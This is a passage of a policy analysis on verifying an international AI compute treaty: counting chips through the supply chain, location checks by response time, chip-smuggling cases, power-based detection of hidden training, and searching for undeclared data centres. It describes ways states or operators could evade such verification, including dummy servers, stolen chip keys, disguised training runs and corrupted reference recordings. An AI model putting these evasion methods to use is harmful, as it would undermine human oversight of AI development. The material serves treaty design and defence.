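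Those who want to prepare disagree about where to start. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start with domestic transparency, because the public can't decide how fast AI should develop without knowing what companies are doing. Ball would start with an arrangement between the United States and China and leave a global one for later. Harack would have companies and governments use existing chips for verification now, while researchers develop stronger methods. MIRI's catalogue of methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), acknowledges that cooperation may be unnecessary if export controls and very strong security preserve the American lead, and someone who thought that likely would start with those measures.

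Under the option-value argument, governments should start with whatever takes longest and is hardest to buy later. Officials can draft guidelines in months, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to seek electricity and building permits. Verification hardware takes years to develop and test, and more money can't quickly raise the number of specialists from 50 to 500. Test clusters and training for new specialists should therefore be among the first priorities. An ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, compared with the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI, so the shortage of people may be harder to fix than the shortage of money.

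## Can AI chips be tracked from factory to data centre?

Tracking new chips requires less new technology than other verification tasks because so few factories make them. Inspectors could probably keep a reliable count until the finished chips leave the packaging plant. The chips then go to server builders, distributors and resellers, and smugglers have used that route to move restricted chips to China. China is also building its own supply chain, and nobody can count its output accurately without Chinese consent.

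### Who controls each stage

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but have other companies make them. TSMC uses ASML's lithography machines to print the processor's circuits onto silicon wafers. In a step called advanced packaging, a plant then mounts the processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates packaging too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield.

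After packaging, chips reach customers by several routes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder, while others go through distributors, which usually sell to small resellers scattered around the world.

| Stage | Who controls it | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines sold, and where they run |
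| Processors | TSMC, for almost all advanced chips | Wafers started, and working processors cut from them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks shipped |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number |
| Servers | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE and others | Chips received and servers shipped |
| Distribution | A few large distributors and many small resellers | Sales records |
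| Data centres | Cloud companies and other owners | Chips installed |

Inspectors can check the early stages against one another. An H100 has five working memory stacks, so a packaging plant that received five million of them can't have finished more than a million H100s. The wafers give a second figure:

working processors = wafers × processors per wafer × yield

A factory could cheat by understating its yield, the share of processors that work. A standard wafer holds about 60 processors the size of an H100, so a factory that started 10,000 wafers a month and reported a yield five percentage points too low could write off 30,000 good processors as scrap every month. Inspectors would have to watch the scrap as well. But the stolen processors would still need 150,000 memory stacks, which would be missing from the memory makers' accounts.

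Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. That would become less certain if a treaty had to cover simpler chips.

### Registries, counts and seals

A chip registry would track chips after they are counted at the factory. The packaging plant would register each chip, and later owners would keep the entry up to date. Avellar and Grunewald want the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces American export controls, to set up a registry. They doubt that it could cover every resale abroad, because foreign governments would have to cooperate. A treaty could require its members to do so, which would make tracking easier in this respect than under export controls.

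Someone also has to check that the entries are true. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its catalogue of verification methods, inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, using existing technology. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres don't train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

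Tamper-evident seals would save inspectors from recounting every chip at each visit. A broken seal on a rack of servers shows that somebody has opened it, though the seal can't keep anyone out. Ansari considers tamper evidence the right standard for governance hardware, as it is for nuclear inspectors, because no device is completely tamper-proof. But 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit in 12 days, so an inspector who came every three months could find the broken seal long after the forbidden run had finished. Cameras would have to record the racks between visits.

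### How a chip can show where it is

A chip can also help to prove its own location. A server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the random number proves that nobody prepared the reply in advance. The server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance d to the chip can't exceed

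d ≤ c × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which brings the limit down to about 1,000 km, and the real distance is usually shorter because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. With several servers, the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

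If a chip replied to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it couldn't be in mainland China, because even a signal at the speed of light couldn't make the round trip in that time. The reply time wouldn't show whether the chip was in Singapore, Malaysia or western Indonesia.

Delaying the reply only makes a chip look farther away, so an operator can use delay to hide a chip's location but not to fake its presence near a server. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a fast private line could shorten the response time enough to make a chip appear to be somewhere else, if the inspector has assumed ordinary internet speeds. Assuming the speed of light instead prevents this, but gives a larger circle of possible locations. Someone who takes over a server can also falsify the timings.

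The most serious weakness is that current chips, according to MIRI, aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. With the key, another device close to the server could answer in the chip's place, and its response times would look normal.

The check is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. But a chip can't respond until it is installed and connected to a network, so the check doesn't work on chips in transit or in a warehouse.

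### How the methods compare

Avellar and Grunewald rate these and other checks on chip exports, considering only methods that could be ready in about a year. A "high" rating means that even a well-funded buyer with links to a state would find the method difficult to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated buyer could evade it, and "low" means that a moderately resourced one could. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not test results.

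| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | How someone might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping and sales documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers, shell companies |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Dummy servers with false labels |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up | Synthetic video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Synthetic video or staging, though unpredictable instructions make this harder |
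| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Replicas, swapped serial numbers |
| Location by response time | High | Not invasive | Stolen keys, compromised servers |

Some of the "high" ratings look generous. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved filling a site with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors can guard against replicas by switching machines on and having the chips sign a message, but that takes longer than reading labels.

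Random return requests require no visit. An official picks serial numbers from the registry, and the owners have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips are in China would struggle to get them back in time. The burden on honest owners would be small, because data centres already replace chips that fail. In one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

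The number of requests depends on how small a leak the inspectors need to find. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, n random requests will hit at least one of them with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, about 300 requests give officials a 95% chance of finding out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 1% would be about 200,000. If only 1,000 chips were missing, officials would need about 60,000 requests to have the same chance of finding out. Under MIRI's limit, 1,000 H100s would be a serious loss. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, such as the one in *A Narrow Path*, the same chips would have to run for more than 30 years to exceed the limit, so tracking could be much looser under a treaty with a higher threshold.

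Export officials also have an easier task than treaty inspectors would, because they only need to know whether a chip has crossed a border, not whether it is in the declared building. A government that moved chips to a secret site on its own territory could fetch one back within 48 hours, and it might also pass the location check. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too imprecise to distinguish two data centres in the same city. Both methods would help detect smuggling between countries, but treaty inspectors would still have to visit sites to catch cheating within a country.

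### What the United States requires so far

American law doesn't yet require exported chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require this, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The bill would also make chip manufacturers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. In early December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the final version. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

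The requirement may be modest. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, companies could meet it with either location tracking or inventory monitoring. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring data centres, now called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but it hasn't said when the requirement starts. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia will keep checking some sites in person. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, or roughly half a percent of Epoch's worldwide count.

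The customer installs a small program on each server to send data about the chips to Nvidia. Newer chips also sign a report on their own configuration, which Nvidia checks against the expected values. This process, called attestation, makes it hard to substitute a fake. According to Nvidia's technical description, Fleet Intelligence offers attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for locating H100s by their response times, so the older hardware may not be a complete obstacle. Until someone turns that prototype into a secure product, inspectors would have to rely on counts, seals and cameras for a large stock of powerful chips.

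Someone who has smuggled a server can also leave Fleet Intelligence off. A missing report is suspicious only if a registry lists the chip as installed and due to report. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. For now, Fleet Intelligence is better at helping honest customers prove their compliance than at finding dishonest ones.

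### How many chips have leaked

Estimates of smuggling differ widely, partly because they measure different things. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. It also linked $4.6 billion of purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation there and in the United States, though a purchase isn't proof of smuggling. Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China* cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that about $12 billion worth of chips allegedly went to China through Megaspeed between March 2024 and June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company counted every chip that Megaspeed deployed. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes the office of Senator Mike Rounds,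 which refers to reports of at least eight networks with deals above $100 million each.

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $12 billion would buy roughly 380,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. The $13.4 million that C4ADS traced would buy only about 430, but on MIRI's assumptions even that many could reach MIRI's limit in under a month.

Some of the newest chips have been diverted too. Bloomberg found Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre, and the server builder Gigabyte confirmed that they had first gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Blackwell chips support attestation, but this helps only if someone requires the owner to use it.

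Nobody has seriously tried to track chips, so this record doesn't show that tracking is impossible. There was no registry, location software was optional, and BIS had a small budget and outdated technology. Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller intends to divert the chips. A treaty could remove much of the problem by banning anonymous resale and requiring manufacturers to ship chips straight to declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten's version would presume that any transfer outside the monitored system is forbidden. Finding chips that smugglers have already moved would still depend on the search for hidden sites.

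The Senate has also passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected in smuggling cases. That could help expose smuggling that documents and software don't reveal, since a scheme with dummy servers relies on the people who build and label them not to report it.

### Chips made in China

All these methods start from companies that the United States and its allies can regulate, but China has its own suppliers. Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes on older lithography machines. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is aiming for 30% of the world DRAM market by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. High-bandwidth memory is made from stacks of DRAM.

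Export controls make this gap in the count more important. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling H200 chips there under licence. The fewer American chips China buys, the less of its computing power a registry of American chips covers, even if every entry is correct.

Foreign governments can see large chip factories and know roughly which machines they contain, but they can't see the yield, which is the share of processors that work. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese factory starts 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 large processors on each. It would produce 180,000 working processors a month at a yield of 30% and 360,000 at 60%. An outsider who couldn't tell the two yields apart could be wrong by more than two million processors a year. Memory shipments would narrow the range only if China opened its memory factories as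 well.

The Match Act, another part of the defence bill, would slow Chinese chip production by restricting sales of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have barred the companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one lets them do so with American permission. This softer rule may also help verification, because engineers who maintain the machines can see whether they are running. Stricter controls would reduce Chinese production further, but would leave fewer foreigners able to monitor it.

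To count chips accurately, inspectors would need to enter Chinese wafer, memory and packaging plants, and China would expect the same access to the plants that supply American companies. China would also need a registry it could check for itself. BIS can rely on location reports that Nvidia's servers collect and Nvidia's keys authenticate, but China has no reason to trust them. A treaty would probably need a joint registry and location servers that both sides control.

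The longer a treaty is delayed, the harder it will be to track chips. Ansari finds that the period in which a few companies dominate chipmaking is shrinking, and may last only about as long as it takes to prepare the more advanced monitoring hardware. That hardware would need 18 months to four years of development and then another four years to spread widely. A treaty signed now could begin with manual counts at a few factories. If governments waited for the hardware, inspectors might have to cover two complete supply chains, and would know much less about the past output of the Chinese one.

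## Can inspectors tell what declared chips are doing?

Inspectors who know that a data centre holds 100,000 H100s still have to find out what the chips compute, because a treaty may let an operator serve an existing model but forbid it to train a new one on the same machines. So far, the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and Ansari finds that none of the three has an independent technical way to check those figures.

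Rival states would want inspections to reveal very little. An inspector with a copy of everything could settle most questions, but the copy would include the model's weights, training data and code, which are worth stealing. Ideally, the inspector would learn only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues say inspectors must confirm both that declared work is what the operator claims and that the known chips did nothing else. The second check is needed because an operator could describe one training run truthfully and leave out another. They consider only large-scale activity, which they define as thousands of chips running for several months. But 2,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, four times MIRI's limit, so MIRI's agreement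 would need finer checks than Baker and colleagues describe.

### Re-running pieces of a training run

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 scheme for confirming declared work uses logs and spot checks. Combined with an earlier technique called proof-of-learning, it works roughly like this:

1. At intervals during training, firmware on the chips saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot.
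2. The chips store the hashes or send them to a server that the inspectors trust. The operator keeps the snapshots and a record of the data it used between them.
3. Inspectors take the logs from a sample of chips and match them to the training runs that the operator declared.
4. They choose some segments at random, load the snapshot at the start of each, repeat the training on the declared data, and compare the result with the next snapshot.

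A match is good evidence that the segment took place as declared. Inspectors can also work out each segment's compute from the model's size and the amount of data, then add up the results.

Inspectors don't have to repeat the whole run. The arithmetic is the same as for random return requests for chips, so if 1% of the logged segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one. This assumes that the log is complete, since no sample can include work that is missing from it, and that inspectors can recognise a false segment when they re-run it. Recognition is difficult because the same computation can give slightly different results on different runs, so inspectors have to accept a near match. If they recognised only half of the false segments, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of catching one, and they would need about 600 to get back to 95%. Sampling is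 also much weaker when false segments are rare. If only one of 10,000 segments were false, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it.

The checks can require a lot of computing or storage. If an operator divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or almost three months on 1,000 H100s. With a million segments, repeating 300 would take less than a day. But a snapshot of a trillion-weight model fills about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing one for each segment would take two million terabytes, unless the operator could recreate them exactly on request.

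Shavit left developing a provably secure and efficient protocol to future work. Baker and colleagues still list as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to mislead a partial re-run.

### A data centre that both sides trust

To repeat a segment, a computer has to process the files that the operator wants to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing anything else, would avoid this, but Shavit considered them too inefficient for training runs of this size. He proposed instead that the two sides agree on a neutral cluster that both trust. Harack and colleagues also include a jointly trusted data centre for confidential checks.

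Both governments would vet the cluster's hardware and software before using it and then guard it together. An operator would deliver its files in encrypted form, the cluster would rerun the sampled segments, and only the verdict would leave the building. Both sides would then erase the files. The same machines could run safety tests on a model or search its training data for forbidden material.

This arrangement reduces the number of chips that a rival has to trust from perhaps 100,000 to perhaps 1,000. The trusted chips should be the same type as the monitored ones, because different hardware gives slightly different results. If a Chinese laboratory trained on Huawei chips, the cluster would probably need some Huawei chips too. The treaty would also have to fix the questions in advance, because many detailed verdicts could gradually reveal how a model works. Nobody has yet built a cluster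 that two rival governments guard together.

A trusted cluster can check only what the operator submits. For anything else, inspectors need evidence from the monitored chips themselves.

### Network taps and on-chip attestation

Chips that train one model together have to combine their results at every step, so they exchange large amounts of data in a regular pattern. A network tap is a device that intercepts this traffic on the links between chips. After both sides had vetted the device, it would compare the traffic with what the declared workload should produce and report any discrepancy. In principle, this could prove that a cluster ran only the declared work. But the traffic can contain parts of the model and its data, so the analysis would have to happen inside a sealed device or on a trusted cluster.

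Engineers could add some taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip. One design, FlexHEG, puts an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The processor could count operations, record hashes of the training data and account for how the chip's time was used. It would erase its secrets if someone broke in. Ansari reports that the designers are confident some variant would work, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

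With on-chip attestation, the AI chip itself provides the evidence. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature, then signs a report of its configuration. Nvidia already uses such reports to spot fake chips. A developer might one day use attestation to prove that a run stayed below a FLOP limit, or that a model got a certain score on a safety test, without revealing the model. Baker and colleagues think that chips with these functions would let inspectors learn more than any other method.

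Current chips can't do this for a frontier training run. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 the protected mode on AI chips didn't yet cover workloads spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. Securing a chip against a state that owns it is harder than finding space for the security hardware. One proposed set of 10,000 security blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's SGX, an older protected mode for ordinary processors.

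Attestation also requires inspectors to trust the chip's manufacturer. Chinese inspectors would have to believe that Nvidia had not built in a back door, and American inspectors would have to believe the same of Huawei.

### Recognising training from its use of electricity

A sensor outside the chip avoids much of this problem, because the inspectors can own it. Training also differs physically from inference. It takes about three times as much computation for the same amount of text, because the chip has to work backwards through the network to compute how each weight should change. The chip then updates the weights, which mostly involves moving data in and out of memory, so it briefly draws less current.

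Robi Rahman of MIRI and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia used sensors that chips already have to detect AI training (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). They took nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of GPU and on servers with up to eight of them. Using data from 1,404 runs, they built a detector that recognised training with 98.2% accuracy and mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. Over five rounds, they disguised training in 20 ways and retrained the detector. It learned to catch every disguise it had seen, but it caught only 43–87% when tested against the hardest unfamiliar disguises, which the researchers created after studying an earlier version of the detector.

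The operator controls the hardware and software that produce these readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their result depends on tamper-resistant counters, a signed connection to the inspectors and protected monitoring software.

Inspectors could instead use their own probes, which need none of these. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. The program caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the fourth it caught 48–88%, which rose to at least 98% when they added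 a rule to detect a drop in current. Inspectors would need access to the servers to install such probes, and would probably have to monitor them on site.

### The November 2026 experiment

A detector that has learned to recognize training may miss a disguise that nobody anticipated. Scher and Thiergart proposed that inspectors instead record the permitted work and treat any departure from it as suspicious. Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne found no earlier test of this idea using sensors outside the chip, so he ran one.

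Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 GPU, at about 200,000 samples a second. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and idling. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to five-second windows of this work, and set an alarm threshold using a separate recording. The monitor checked a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

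The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, but this figure comes from the recordings used to develop it. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes, and the median delay before the alarm was three seconds.

The monitor also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was running inference for only 0.475 of those hours. It raised no false alarms during that time, though so short a test can't rule out a rate of up to about six an hour.

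Kimpson also tested what happens when the recording of permitted work is faulty. When the recording left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice immediately. Other faults gave no warning. In one test, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and never raised an alarm on declared work. The same can happen if the operator trains a model while inspectors are making the recording. The absence of alarms therefore doesn't prove compliance. Kimpson advises inspectors to witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and regularly run known training to test the alarm. That training has to resemble the hidden work they are worried about, because a faulty monitor may still catch more obvious work.

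An alarm doesn't prove that somebody trained a model, because the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. The method needs a rule that operators must declare all their work, and inspectors who can find out why an alarm went off.

### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson's model had 168 million weights and ran on one chip. A commercial data centre runs many models that are much larger, and inspectors would have to record every declared workload and repeat the recordings often. In one of his checks, a reference recorded in a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

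If 100,000 chips each had a monitor with his overall false-alarm rate, inspectors would also get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could perhaps respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms at the same time, since a frontier run needs that many, but nobody has tested such a rule.

The evidence is mixed on whether a detector still works outside the setting it was developed in. When Rahman and Tajdari left one type of GPU out of the training data, their detector still classified more than 99% of undisguised work on that GPU correctly. But when Kimpson tried two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from the same GPU model those two had used, one mistook all prompt-reading for training, and the other completely missed one of the hidden runs.

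Large training runs may also be easier for inspectors to detect. Thousands of chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls with them. This rhythm is barely visible on a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari likewise found training easier to detect on several GPUs than on one, and they caught at least 99.6% of the multi-GPU training even when it was disguised.

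Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in the simulated power use of an entire site, using a program that follows it even when it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that takes two readings a second, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes. It raised false alarms in 1% of the records in which inference was the main work, alongside a few small training and fine-tuning runs. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a day the program caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, disguised training needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

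| Study | What the researchers measured | Main result | Hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from inside nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% of unfamiliar disguises caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current of one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Supply current of one H200 | All 188 hidden episodes caught | All 188 missed with a faulty reference |
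| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of undisguised runs caught | 87% of disguised runs caught within a day |

The simulation is the only one of these studies to cover a whole data centre, but it uses no measurements from one. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published figures but had to construct the inference part themselves. Other work with a regular rhythm could also set off the alarm. Small training runs that the treaty allows could do the same, so the method is best suited to a site where all training is forbidden.

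### How much computation could a power meter miss?

If a treaty allows some training, inspectors also need to know how much computation took place. They could confirm the declared work by re-running samples of it, then subtract it from a total estimated from the site's energy use. Any remainder would be undeclared computation.

The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, depending mostly on the number format. Suppose an operator declares D operations, each of which may cost anything from a to b. If the energy for cooling and other overhead is uncertain by ΔE, and a hidden operation costs at least c, the energy reading can't rule out a number of hidden operations as large as

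H = [(b − a) × D + ΔE] / c

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Even when inspectors know the declared number format, a calculation based on this limit can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. It is a worst case, but in a test the researchers fitted in hidden work equal to at least 0.41 times full capacity.

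Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty by re-running the declared work and measuring the energy it uses. This lowers the bound to 0.34, but only if they know the chip's clock speed, which no available method can reliably determine. Without the clock speed, re-running barely helps. If inspectors can also assume that the hidden work resembles two realistic workloads the researchers measured, and that the chip stays in use throughout, the bound falls to 0.059.

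Whether 0.059 is good enough depends on the treaty's compute threshold. If the figure held for a site with 100,000 H100s, which nobody has shown, the undetected capacity could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two days. It would need more than five years to reach the 10^27 FLOP threshold in *A Narrow Path*. Energy accounting might one day be precise enough to verify a high threshold, but it looks far too imprecise for a low one.

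### Six layers of evidence

No single method seems reliable enough, so Baker and colleagues propose six that are largely independent. The three technical methods are security features in the chips, network taps, and outside sensors combined with re-running computations. The other three depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would give employees a protected and narrowly defined way to report violations, interviews could reveal inconsistencies in what staff say, and national intelligence agencies could gather information without the other side's permission.

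The benefit of combining them is easy to calculate. If each of three layers would miss a violation 20% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all three miss it with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or less than 1%. If the same weakness defeats all three, the probability is still 20%. Some of the six layers do share weaknesses. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on the same employees, and work less well when few people know about a violation or when those people are loyal. A company that made both the chips and the taps could compromise two technical layers at once.

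More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of six layers raised a false alarm in 5% of inspection periods, an honest operator would face at least one in about a quarter of them. It would make sense for inspectors to check an alarm from one layer against another layer before accusing anyone.

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. They base this on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, not on tests, and they expect that evaders could still get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They also warn that verification could concentrate power. If a device can both check and disable a chip, they suggest that several parties should have to approve its use for enforcement.

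### Can access replace missing technology?

The table shows how far each method has got. Ansari uses "near-term" for methods that need more engineering but no fundamental research.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Other assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, seals and cameras | Deployable now, for site visits | MIRI: could start almost immediately |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Not rated, as they aren't hardware | Baker and colleagues: need little preparation, but effectiveness is unclear |
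| Power monitoring | Deployable now for coarse detection, near-term for identifying AI work | Scher and Thiergart: unclear how stable and specific the signals are |
| Re-running logged segments | Needs research | Baker and colleagues: tests for misleading code and data still to be developed |
| Jointly trusted data centre | No separate rating | Baker and colleagues: still to be built |
| Network taps | Needs research, for FlexHEG | Baker and colleagues: analysis of the traffic unsolved |
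| On-chip attestation | Needs research | Scher and colleagues: two to five more years for secure monitoring in the chips |

Until better tools exist, MIRI's agreement would rely on access, with inspectors on site and unverifiable chips switched off.

Inspectors can verify that declared chips are switched off. They disconnect the racks, seal them, point cameras at them and put a meter on the power supply. They learn nothing about anyone's models, and checking that the racks draw no power is far easier than working out what a running chip computes. Someone has to respond quickly if a seal breaks or the power comes on, but existing technology is enough for all of this. The drawback is the cost of leaving chips idle. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s are worth $3.1 billion.

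Access is a much poorer substitute for technical methods when the chips are running. Inspectors can read code, examine logs, question engineers and watch an approved job start. But they can't directly observe what a chip computes, and the control-room screens show only what the operator's software reports. Visits are also labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Ansari cites a framework for AI audits whose strictest level combines short-notice inspections with hardware checks and constant monitoring. Its designers say this level isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Reading the code and logs also exposes the secrets that the technical methods are supposed to protect.

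Even the more promising technical methods require access, because someone has to clamp probes to cables, witness reference recordings and investigate alarms. Inspectors and instruments therefore work better together than alone.

A treaty that shut down large clusters could begin with existing tools. But MIRI's agreement would let companies keep serving models, and governments don't yet have a method of verifying this use that has worked in a real data centre against a determined state. They could make verification easier by limiting each declared site to a short list of standard inference workloads, because inspectors would then make fewer recordings and have fewer false alarms to explain. Operators whose work wasn't on the list would have to wait for inspectors to record it, or leave their chips off.

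## Can hidden data centres be found?

Inspectors can seal racks, clamp sensors to cables and question operators only at sites they know about. A government that wanted to break a compute treaty might prefer a site it never declared, so verification also requires a search for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this search the part of verification most likely to fail. They conclude that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts (MW), is mostly detectable if nobody hides it, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They think deliberate concealment would make it impossible to rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

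### What gives a large site away

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site that draws 10 MW has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat. Cooling equipment is therefore the best clue visible from above. Epoch AI, a research group, catalogues AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Together, these features distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or a factory.

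The fans also indicate the size of the site. Researchers count them, measure their diameter and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which gave an estimate of 210.5 MW. A permit document implied almost exactly the same figure. Most estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

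Construction gives an early warning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia using satellite images and company disclosures. Builders began clearing land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later, when coloured streaks in a satellite image showed that some cooling fans were turning. By August 2026 the site held an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours. However, Huawei wasn't hiding the site. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced its progress.

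Researchers usually start with a lead like that. For example, they learned from a newspaper that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, found freshly cleared land there in satellite images, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Searching a whole country without a lead would be much harder.

Documents and people can also provide clues. Utility records can reveal an electricity load that hardly changes between day and night, unlike that of most commercial buildings. Sales records show who bought chips, and generators usually need an air-quality permit. Builders, suppliers and engineers also know about the site.

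### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten rate four ways of finding a site that nobody has tried to hide. The columns give its size in H100-equivalents.

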